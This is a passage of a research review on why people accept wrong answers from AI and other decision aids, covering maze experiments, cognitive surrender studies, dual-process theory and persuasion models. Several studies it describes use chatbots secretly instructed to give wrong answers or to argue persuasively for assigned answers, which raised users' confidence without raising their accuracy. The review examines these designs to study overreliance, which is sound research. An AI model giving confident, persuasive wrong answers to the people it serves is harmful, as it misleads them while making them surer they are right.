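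Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route on the maze, and when the AI was wrong this route passed through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Across five studies the team recruited 731 people online, paying $4 for about 20 minutes.

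Study 1 had 340 participants, half of whom saw the highlighted route. Half did easy and medium mazes and the rest did only hard ones. Study 2 added 170 people who got the route in words ("left, up, right…"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. Study 4 had 114 participants, all on hard mazes, who earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. These are the estimated differences in how often people accepted wrong suggestions:

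| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium mazes vs easy mazes, no route shown | | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| No route vs highlighted route | easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No route vs highlighted route | medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No route vs highlighted route | hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route vs highlighted route | medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
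| Written route vs highlighted route | hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus vs 50-cent bonus | hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| No route vs highlighted route, with bonuses | hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first. The numbers are almost certainly log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route as with it, and about 2.5 times as high for 1 cent as for 50 cents.

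The comparison between written and highlighted routes is probably the best evidence here, because both give the same information about the same maze and differ only in the effort needed to use it. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret. Larger mazes take more effort, but people are also more likely to get them wrong, and the team had discarded any medium or hard maze that all six of its test workers solved. Some participants may therefore have checked a wrong suggestion and still agreed with it.

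The payment result is in the direction the formula predicts, but its size is puzzling. With the AI wrong about a fifth of the time and d at 0.8, a check was worth about 0.16 cents in the low-bonus half and 8 cents in the high-bonus half. At the rate participants were earning, those amounts equal half a second and 24 seconds of work. Nobody can check a 50-by-50 maze in half a second, so if only money mattered, participants should have accepted every suggestion when the bonus was 1 cent. A fiftyfold rise in the bonus changed the odds by a factor of 2.5, which suggests that people checked mostly for other reasons. Some said they enjoyed the mazes. The estimate also rests on few observations, since each person seems to have met only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level.

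The mazes also show how much f matters. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so someone who worked through every maze alone would be right only 3.5 percentage points more often than the AI, which is worth 1.75 cents on a 50-cent maze. On the hard mazes, where people presumably did worse, ignoring the AI may well have lost them money.

#### When the error is obvious

Study 3 tested whether overreliance can fall to zero. On hard mazes, 16 new participants saw a route that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 others saw a route that turned blue after crossing a wall. The team compared both groups with the people already tested. Participants who saw the route that turned blue accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

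That is what the effort explanation predicts when checking takes almost no effort. But 15 people with about three wrong suggestions each had only about 45 chances to err, and the team had not registered any hypothesis in advance. Besides making checking easy, the blue line practically labels the answer as wrong, which raises e in the formula to nearly 1 for that maze. A real system that could mark the step where it went wrong would not need to give the wrong answer.

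#### Putting a price on the explanation

In Study 5, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and doing it with the highlighted or written route as well, for fewer credits. The pay for the option with the route dropped each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it. After five choices, the difference in pay between the two options showed how many credits they would give up for the route. They valued the highlighted route 18.6 credits more than the written one (9.5 to 27.8), and 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (5.2 to 28.7). On medium mazes, 18.6 credits were worth just under 2 cents.

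Vasconcelos and colleagues take this to confirm that people weigh costs and benefits when they decide whether to rely on the AI. What people paid matches the effect on overreliance well for highlighted and written routes, since they paid more for the one that had reduced overreliance. The match is poorer for maze size, because people valued the route more on medium mazes than on easy ones, but in Study 1 it had not clearly reduced overreliance on either. Participants also earned credits only for correct answers, so the price reflects both the effort they hoped to save and the accuracy they hoped to gain.

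### Whether AI saves effort

The trade makes sense only if accepting a machine's answer is less work. The students in Skitka's study reported no less effort with their aid than without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found that participants saved effort but hardly any time.

One study used 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarising an article. In it, 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 836 did them, either alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. But times with and without AI did not differ overall, although AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The predictions were accurate to within a few seconds for working alone but almost a minute too short for working with AI.

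People who used AI still rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was significant on 15 of the 24 tasks, but AI users were significantly faster on only three. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, so an easy task feels quick. The effort score averages answers about mental demand, hurry, hard work, stress and how successful people felt, so part of the drop may reflect confidence in the result.

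One logic problem took people 111 seconds longer with AI, although others had predicted that AI would save more than two minutes on it. The model gave long, technical answers, and people had to work out what they meant. Newer models might do better on that problem, but faster ones would not help much, since GPT-4o replied in under three seconds and people spent the time writing the request and reading the answer.

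In the formula, c therefore includes felt effort as well as time, so measuring only time would give the wrong value. Users have already written the request by the time the answer appears, so that effort should affect whether they use AI but not whether they check its answer. The study provides little evidence about checking itself, because Yu and colleagues removed incorrect and careless answers before comparing times and effort. The comparison therefore excludes any answers in which people saved effort by passing on the model's mistakes.

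### Inferring the cost from the behaviour

Nobody can observe c directly, so the formula can be circular, like the reply about the effort of weighing advice. In the worked example, some cost above or below 4.8 cents will fit whether the user accepts or rejects a wrong answer, but a cost chosen to fit the user's behavior doesn't predict it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues come close to judging a task's effort by its results when they explain findings that don't fit. Before the maze experiments, they registered two studies in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages of one paragraph or five. The effects looked small, so they stopped early and did not report the numbers. They now think that five paragraphs were no harder than one because people could skim for key words. In one study 7 of 17 participants mentioned skimming, scanning or searching, and in the other 17 of 57 did. This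 is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result. If the effects had been large, five paragraphs would have counted as the harder condition, as planned.

They also give two accounts of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before or while they see the AI's answer and that reduced overreliance in earlier work. In one place they suggest that it makes the task harder, and in another that it makes relying on the AI take more effort. Making reliance take more effort would reduce overreliance, but making the task harder should increase it, judging by their own comparison of easy and medium mazes.

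The solution is to measure the effort independently. Payne, Bettman and Johnson's step counts do this, as do the prices in Study 5, with the reservations above. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* measured how much people disliked one part of a search strategy, judging which group had more items, by letting them choose between that task and an easier one. Of 50 people, 46 mostly avoided the judging task. McGuire and Botvinick (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs*, used brain scans to link the registering of decision costs to the lateral prefrontal cortex, though the scans don't give those costs a monetary value.

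An experimenter could also infer c from someone's behaviour in one situation and use it to predict their behaviour in another. Suppose someone checks when a mistake costs $1.50 but not when it costs $1. If e is 0.06, d is 0.8 and f is zero, their c is between 4.8 and 7.2 cents. They should then check an aid that is wrong 20% of the time even when a mistake costs $1, because the check is worth 16 cents. They should not check one that is wrong 2% of the time even when a mistake costs $2, because the check is worth only 3.2 cents. If they do otherwise, the formula doesn't describe their behaviour. The maze experiments varied the bonus and the ease of checking but kept the AI wrong about one time in five, so they can't show whether a c estimated at one error rate holds at another.

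## System 1 and System 2 as an account of accepting a machine's answer

The explanation based on a trade-off between effort and accuracy assumes that people consider whether to check a machine's answer. Theories of fast and slow thinking suggest that they often don't, because an answer that feels right gives them no reason to consider it.

Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) argues that fast, automatic processes typically produce a default answer, which the person gives unless slower reasoning intervenes. In the printed version of his 2002 Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman writes that System 2 monitors the quality of a person's judgments, so any judgment a person states has at least passed this monitor. Kahneman and Frederick's *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) suggests that the monitoring is usually lax and lets many quick judgments through, including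 wrong ones.

Kahneman's example is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Nearly everyone says that 10 cents came to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) consists of puzzles like this one, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought.

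Someone who thinks of "10 cents" may notice that something is off and may then add up the prices, but slow thinking doesn't always produce a better answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026), on decisions made with generative AI, distinguishes setting the first answer aside to consider others from rationalisation, which uses slow thinking to justify the first answer. For example, someone may reason that $1 plus 10 cents makes $1.10, which takes some effort but leaves the answer wrong.

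In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) argues that critical assumptions of dual-process models are poorly conceived. However, the sequence from fast to slow thinking is still useful for asking where in a person's reasoning a machine's answer takes effect.

### Where the machine's answer comes in

Suppose a chatbot answers "10 cents". It could lead someone to the wrong answer in three ways:

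- The person reads the reply before thinking about the puzzle, so the first answer comes from the screen.
- The person has already thought of 10 cents and has a slight doubt, which disappears when the chatbot agrees.
- The person has noticed that 10 cents can't be right, and asks the chatbot instead of working out the price.

The person clearly chooses to avoid effort only in the last case. In the other two, people save effort without deciding to, so telling them that a mistake would have serious consequences may not help unless it makes them more watchful beforehand.

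An experimenter could separate these cases by having the chatbot give a wrong answer that nobody thinks of unprompted, such as 25 cents. People who accept that answer can't be doing so because the chatbot agreed with their impulse and removed a doubt, so they must be taking their first answer from the screen or using the chatbot in place of working it out. Asking people for an answer before showing the chatbot's reply, as some interfaces do to make them think, would also reveal their impulse.

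### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, think the two-system picture is incomplete because it assumes all thinking happens inside the head. They add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which is reasoning done by AI. They describe it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic (responsive to the person and the situation). A person can use its output to help with slow thinking, or adopt the output with little thought.

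They call the second pattern cognitive surrender and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, an older term for handing a particular task to a tool. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, he says, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without realising it. According to the same article, though, deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

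Shaw and Nave tested the idea in three preregistered experiments, with their hypotheses recorded in advance. Including a small online replication, the experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The paper is a preprint from January 2026, and as of October it seems to have no journal version or formal reply.

In Study 1, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles. The puzzles were based on earlier work that reworded the test because many people already know the originals. 121 participants worked alone, and 238 could open a GPT-4o chat window on every puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the quick wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, it would give a confident explanation for either 5 cents, the right answer, or 10 cents, the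 wrong one.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The chatbot figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

Shaw and Nave report that, across all three studies, correct responding was over 16 times greater when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but this is a ratio of odds. In Study 1, the share of correct answers was a little over twice as high (71.0% against 31.5%).

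Sensible reliance on a good adviser would also produce a large gap, and participants had little reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time on short puzzles. Even with this chatbot, they averaged about 51% across both kinds of puzzle, slightly better than people working alone.

Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for people without it, and those who had seen more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This fits the idea that a fluent answer reduces the doubt that would otherwise prompt slow thinking. But participants gave a single rating after all seven puzzles, so the ratings can't show that confidence came first and stopped them from checking.

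### How many of the errors the chatbot caused

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" alone still counts as having followed wrong advice if they open the chat and read the same answer. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and most wrong answers to puzzles of this kind are the quick one. If the people who opened the chat were about as good at the puzzles as those working alone, about 54 of the 80 percentage points would have occurred without the chatbot, leaving about 26 to attribute to it.

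The drop in accuracy gives nearly the same figure. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it scored 14.3 points lower than people working alone. They opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If having access made no difference when they left the chat closed, the drop on the puzzles where they opened it was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points.

So the chatbot probably caused about a third of the errors that Shaw and Nave count as surrender. That is still a substantial effect, and it matters most for the two-system account because these errors came from people who would have rejected "10 cents" by themselves.

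It is unclear how the chatbot influenced participants' thinking, because its wrong answer always matched the usual impulse and so could have worked in any of the three ways. Participants had usually read the puzzle before they opened the chat, so their first answer is less likely to have come from the screen, although some may have copied the puzzle across without reading it. Shaw and Nave's results would look the same whether the chatbot had settled a doubt or replaced the working-out.

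The effort explanation also predicts that people will sometimes fail to check answers they reached alone. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, many people don't check their own answer of "10 cents", though doing so takes one addition.

#### Optional consultation

Participants chose whether to open the chat, which is closer to how people use chatbots than an experiment that shows everyone the AI's answer. The 79.8% therefore covers only people who had asked for help on that puzzle. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people opened the chat and followed its answer about 42% of the time.

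Unlike a pilot who receives a fire warning, someone who types a question into a chat window has already decided that an answer would be useful. People who ask for advice may therefore follow it more often than people who receive the same advice unasked. Nave's description of surrender, in which the person doesn't recognise that the AI has made the decision, is also hard to apply to participants who had just asked the AI for the answer.

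In Studies 2 and 3, Shaw and Nave compared "AI-Users", who opened the chat at least twice, with "Independents", who opened it once or never. Participants' own use of the chat determined their group, so the comparison is not randomized. The more people used the AI, the more closely their accuracy followed the AI's. This is almost a mathematical consequence of copying, since a person who copies more answers from any source will score closer to that source.

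### A thirty-second limit

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI by suppressing slow thinking. Study 2 tested this with 485 people, some in the laboratory and most online. Of these, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle.

On that puzzle, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the limit opened the chat slightly less often than the others (49.9% versus 53.9%). When they did open it, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). They followed its right answers less often (67.4% versus 80.3%), though the limit's effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly.

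Neither the two-system account nor the effort explanation predicts this flat rate, since people with less time to think should accept more wrong answers. The most likely reason is that using the chatbot also takes time. People had to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer within 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave scored running out of time as a wrong answer. Someone who ran out of time while reading the chatbot's wrong answer, "10 cents", probably doesn't count as having followed it. So people may have been more inclined to accept wrong answers under time pressure even though the rate stayed flat.

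When Shaw and Nave analyze all three studies together, they do find that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. Most of that change comes from what happened after people rejected a wrong answer. The share who replaced it with the right one fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. So a hurried person who rejected "10 cents" was less likely to reach the correct answer, 5 cents, which is a failure of slow thinking rather than surrender to the machine.

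The chatbot helped people in a hurry when it was right. Under the time limit, AI-Users solved 71.3% of the puzzles that the chatbot answered correctly, while Independents averaged 34.0% over all their puzzles.

### Pay and feedback together

Study 3 had 450 online participants. Shaw and Nave paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Again, everyone solved one puzzle alone.

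Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, up from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had not simply become less willing to follow the chatbot. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that motivation and feedback bring back slow thinking and reduce surrender to the chatbot.

However, pay and feedback also raised people's unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. This 21.8-point rise is almost the same as the 22.3-point rise in overrides. People who had become better at the puzzles would reject more wrong answers even if their attitude to the chatbot had not changed. The table compares how often people were wrong when working alone with how often they gave the chatbot's wrong answer after opening the chat.

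| Study and condition | Wrong without AI | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 54.2% | 79.8% | 25.6 points |
| Study 2, no time limit | 53.1% | 74.6% | 21.5 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 4.9 points |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 57.6% | 80.0% | 22.4 points |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 35.8% | 57.7% | 21.9 points |

The differences only roughly measure the chatbot's effect, because some people working alone will have made other mistakes, and people who opened the chat may have differed from the rest. The 4.9 is probably too low, since running out of time counts as an error in the column for people without AI but probably not as following advice. In Study 3, the difference is almost the same with and without pay and feedback.

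Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Without pay and feedback, people were 11.7 percentage points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than alone (30.7% against 42.4%). With pay and feedback, they were 18.7 points less accurate (45.5% against 64.2%). The increase is within sampling error, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

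The improvement with pay and feedback could come entirely from better puzzle-solving, which weakens the claim that they taught people to supervise the AI. That possibility still fits the effort explanation, which predicts that pay makes people think harder. People who think harder about the bat and the ball will both solve the puzzle and see that the chatbot is wrong.

Study 3 also can't show whether the effect came from pay or feedback. In the formula, pay raises the loss from a wrong answer, which makes checking more worthwhile. Feedback can raise people's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and it can show them that the obvious answer to such puzzles is usually wrong. An experiment would need four groups to separate the two: neither, pay only, feedback only, and both.

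Shaw and Nave argue that if people were only relying on a rule of thumb about the AI's accuracy, feedback should have weakened their deference, so they take the remaining deference as evidence of surrender. But each person had six puzzles with the chatbot, which gave wrong answers on about three, and opened the chat on only some of those. That gave them very little experience to learn from that the chatbot was unreliable.

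### What the experiments count as surrender

Shaw and Nave examine trials in which a person opens the chat and gets a wrong answer. In 73.2% of these trials the person gave that answer, which they count as surrender. In 19.7% the person rejected it and gave the right answer, which they count as offloading. The remaining 7.1% were failed overrides, in which the person rejected the chat's answer but gave another wrong one.

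These labels don't match the definitions. Surrender means accepting an answer with little scrutiny, but the label also covers someone who thought hard, reached 10 cents by rationalising and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer. "Offloading" is an odd name for rejecting the chatbot's answer and solving the puzzle oneself, since that person has delegated nothing. Shaw and Nave make a claim about how much thinking people did, but their evidence is accuracy, confidence and whether people followed the chatbot, which are all outcomes.

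They also write that surrender reflects "a reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving", because people treat fluent and confident answers as authoritative. If so, cognitive surrender is closer to the authority hypothesis than to the cognitive miser hypothesis. In Study 1, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. But, as with Skitka's students, this correlation also fits the effort explanation. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have rated their trust to match what they had just done.

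In Study 1, people who scored higher on need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong, but those who opened it were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice. Study 2 also found no reliable link between need for cognition and following advice. In the pooled data, however, each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with roughly half the odds of surrender relative to offloading. People with a high need for cognition may avoid wrong advice mostly by consulting the chatbot less often.

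None of this requires a third system. In the sequence that Evans and Stanovich describe, a chatbot's "10 cents" can be a default that slow thinking fails to correct, just as a friend's "10 cents" would be. Shaw and Nave anticipate this objection and argue that AI is more than a tool because people can delegate any kind of reasoning to it at any moment. To show that this changes how people think, they would need to compare AI with another source, such as a human adviser or a printed answer key with the same error rate, but their experiments include no such comparison. They also describe surrender as broader than automation bias, but they measured a commission error, since the puzzle itself contains the information that contradicts the wrong answer.

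*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It objects that studies like these score answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether people stop withholding judgment when they have AI. People became less willing to say "I don't know" when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded. The chatbot's effect may therefore begin when an unsure person decides whether to answer, which is earlier than Shaw and Nave's measures can detect.

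### Turning to AI as a habit

If people ask a chatbot often enough, asking may become automatic. Students who see the bat-and-ball puzzle would then open the chat before thinking of an answer. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, call this a new System 1 habit, in which seeing a problem prompts students to hand it to AI without deliberation. They propose that repeated use strengthens the habit and that trust speeds this up.

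In a survey conducted between April and June 2025, 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities rated their trust in generative AI and how routinely they used it in coursework, along with their habits of reflection, need to understand, and critical thinking. Heavier users reported less of all three habits, with standardised coefficients (which run roughly from −1 to 1) of −0.66 for reflection, −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64).

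The hypotheses assume a System 1 habit that the survey did not measure. No question recorded how quickly students turned to AI or whether they did so without thinking. A student who carefully decides that a chatbot is the best way through a dull assignment would look the same in these data as one who opens it by reflex.

The survey also questioned students only once, so it can't show whether routine AI use makes students less reflective, less reflective students use AI more, or a heavy workload causes both. Choudhuri and colleagues say they report associations, not causation, but they also write about the "effects" of AI use and conclude that trust works entirely through use, which is a causal claim. The students were also describing their own thinking, which people do unreliably. The pilots, for example, remembered warning signs that had not been there.

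Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. The estimate for the need to understand is −0.21, but its 95% interval is printed as 0.09 to 0.34, probably because minus signs are missing. The interval for the indirect effect of trust on reflection is printed as −0.54 to −0.45, which doesn't include the estimate of −0.39. The general pattern probably still holds, but the exact figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

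*Faster Completion, Less Learning* has a similar problem. This 2026 study of mathematics learning reports that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students gained, and interprets this as surrender across a whole population. It points out that calculators and search engines brought no comparable loss. The interpretation may well be right, but falling study time and weaker knowledge can't show whether students accepted answers without scrutiny or deliberately chose to spend their time elsewhere.

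A habit, unlike a trade of effort against accuracy, should persist when it no longer brings a benefit, and this difference can be tested. Problems like the logic problem that took people 111 seconds longer with GPT-4o would suit such a test. Students who turn to AI by habit should keep using it on these problems even after they have learned that working alone is quicker and easier, while students who are saving effort should stop. The test would have to record when students open the chat and follow them over several months.

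## Two routes to persuasion applied to algorithmic advice

A decision aid's answer is a message from a source, and two theories of persuasion from around 1980 use effort to explain when people judge a message by its content and when they judge it by who sent it. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes a central route, in which people think through the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which means working through the content, from heuristic processing, which means judging by simple cues.

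In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) describe heuristics as learned rules such as "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength". Someone who follows a decision aid because computers are usually right is using the same kind of rule. According to both theories, people think carefully only when they are able and willing to.

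Decision aids differ in how well they fit these theories. A fire alarm gives no arguments, so the equivalent of careful reading is checking the other instruments. A chatbot gives an answer and arguments for it, much like the speakers in persuasion experiments.

### Telling the routes apart

Researchers can't see which route someone takes, so they infer it from what changes the person's mind. They infer that people thought about the arguments if strong ones persuade them much more than weak ones, and that people used the source as a cue if the same arguments persuade them more when they come from an expert. An experiment can vary the strength of the arguments, the expertise of the source, and how much the issue matters to the participants.

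Chaiken (1980) ran an early test of this kind. Undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates, and who gave two or six arguments for a change in university policy. Students who expected to discuss the issue later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the administrator. Students who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more if they liked him, however many arguments he gave.

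People can notice that a list of arguments is long without thinking about any of them, so Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They played 145 students a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version cited data, such as a reversal of falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the message's author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

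Half the students were told that the proposal came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. Half were also told that the change might happen the following year, which would affect them, and half that it might happen in ten years. The table gives their average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

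| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | High-school source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

For students whom the exam would affect, strong arguments raised the score by about 1.1 on average, and the expert source raised it by about 0.1. For the other students, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3, and the expert source raised it by about 0.7.

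The case closest to automation bias is an expert source with weak arguments. Students given this combination leaned towards the exam if they had nothing at stake and against it otherwise. But with about 18 students per group, this difference was not statistically reliable, and the overall finding that involvement weakened the effect of expertise only just reached significance. Involved students remembered no more of the arguments than the others did. Petty and colleagues infer that involved students evaluated the arguments more, but they did not record what the students were thinking.

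### Thinking until confident enough

Chaiken's model also describes when people stop thinking. Its least-effort principle holds that people prefer the easier route, other things being equal. Its sufficiency principle holds that they will make more effort to reach the level of confidence they want, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood call the sufficiency threshold. People first try to reach it with heuristics, and think systematically only if heuristics fall short and they have the time and attention.

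Suppose a pilot wants to be 90% sure before he shuts down an engine. If a checklist he trusts makes him 95% sure, he has no reason to read the gauges. He would read them if the stakes made him want to be 99% sure, or if earlier mistakes by the checklist had left him only 80% sure. A silent alarm can also keep him from reading the gauges, because silence is a cue that all is well.

This is close to satisficing, with confidence as the standard. It differs from simple laziness because doubt alone can make people think. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people with an important task processed a great deal systematically whatever message they read. People with an unimportant task did so only when the message contained information that clashed with what they had been led to expect.

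A user with little at stake may therefore still question an aid after noticing evidence against it. The participants in that experiment had the conflicting information in front of them, but a pilot who gets a fire warning has to look elsewhere for evidence against it, and has no reason to if he trusts the warning.

### When the source colours the content

People can also use the source and the content together, and Chaiken's model allows for three results. If people think carefully and find that the content contradicts the source cue, the content can override the cue (attenuation). If the two agree, their effects can add together (additivity). If the content is ambiguous, the cue can influence how people read it (bias).

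Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, found all three in one experiment. Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants learned that their opinions would matter a lot and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others learned that individual opinions did not matter and that it would go on sale elsewhere.

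Participants then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description. Those with an unimportant task followed the source, whatever the arguments. Those with an important task relied on the arguments alone when these clearly contradicted the source, and on both when the two agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source also affected what participants with an important task thought about the description. Those who read the *Consumer Reports* version had more favourable thoughts about the same description, which led them to rate the machine more highly.

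*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a preliminary test with a similar result. When the message was ambiguous, a highly credible source biased the thoughts of sad students and influenced their attitudes more than those of happy students. Sad people tend to read arguments more closely than happy people, so close reading doesn't seem to protect against this bias.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe another experiment, by Darke and colleagues, in which students had no arguments to read. They learned only that 80% of students supported or opposed comprehensive exams, in a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people. Students whom the exams would affect came up with thoughts that favoured the majority's view, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. They gave more weight to the larger poll, whereas students whom the exams would not affect followed the majority whatever the size of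 the poll. Motivated people therefore judged the quality of the cue better, but they also came up with their own reasons for agreeing with it.

#### Why careful readers can accept wrong advice

Suppose a radiologist knows that an aid is right 94% of the time, so the odds that it is right are about 16 to 1 before she looks at the image. The aid reports that a mammogram is normal. She then studies the image and sees a shadow that would be 20 times as likely if the aid were wrong as if it were right. If she weighs both facts fairly, the chance that the aid is right falls to about 44%, and she should reject its answer. But if the word "normal" makes the shadow look harmless, so that it seems only 5 times as likely, she will put the chance at about 76% and accept the answer.

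She was right to trust the aid at the start, but she mistakenly counted its answer again when she read the image. Looking for longer may not help, because the aid's answer affects everything she sees.

This bias lowers *d*, the formula's term for the chance that a check catches an error. Lowering *d* from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the value of a check, from 4.8 cents to 2.4 in the earlier example. Higher stakes may make people check more often but won't make the checks less biased.

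The answering-machine experiment shows that a source can influence careful readers. It does not show that the source leads them into error, because there was no correct opinion of the XT-100. Relying on *Consumer Reports* to interpret a mixed description may have been sensible. Applying the result to decision aids therefore requires experiments in which the advice can be judged right or wrong.

Careful thinking can also serve a motive other than accuracy. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students read a balanced essay before discussing it with a partner whose opinion they already knew. Students who had read stories about getting along with people agreed with the partner much more than those who had read stories about finding the truth, though both groups listed the same number of thoughts. An employee whose manager favours an AI system could think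 hard about its recommendation and still agree with it.

### Experiments with AI advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these theories with an adviser that is sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an "advisor". This was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, which was told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation.

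In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about, and it was right for about half of the students. Drawing on Petty and Cacioppo's model, the team predicted that students whose advisor had a poor record would think harder and so be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The results did not support this prediction. Students adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. But across the three groups they adopted 82% of its wrong answers and 76% of its right ones, a difference that was not significant. The advantage of right answers on the confidence measure was significantly smaller when the advisor had always been wrong than when it had always been right, which is the opposite of the prediction.

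There was more support for the prediction that an advisor that is always wrong prompts less thinking than one that is right half the time, because people can simply do the opposite of what it says. The advantage of right answers was larger with the half-right advisor when measured by students' confidence, but the difference was only marginally significant when measured by which answer they chose (p = 0.053). Jones and colleagues advise caution about this result because each group had about 40 students and right answers had no overall advantage.

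The sufficiency principle fits the students' confidence better. On the final question, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after a conversation that typically lasted just over a minute, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. People have no reason to keep thinking once a conversation has made them more confident than they wanted to be, even if it has brought them no closer to the right answer.

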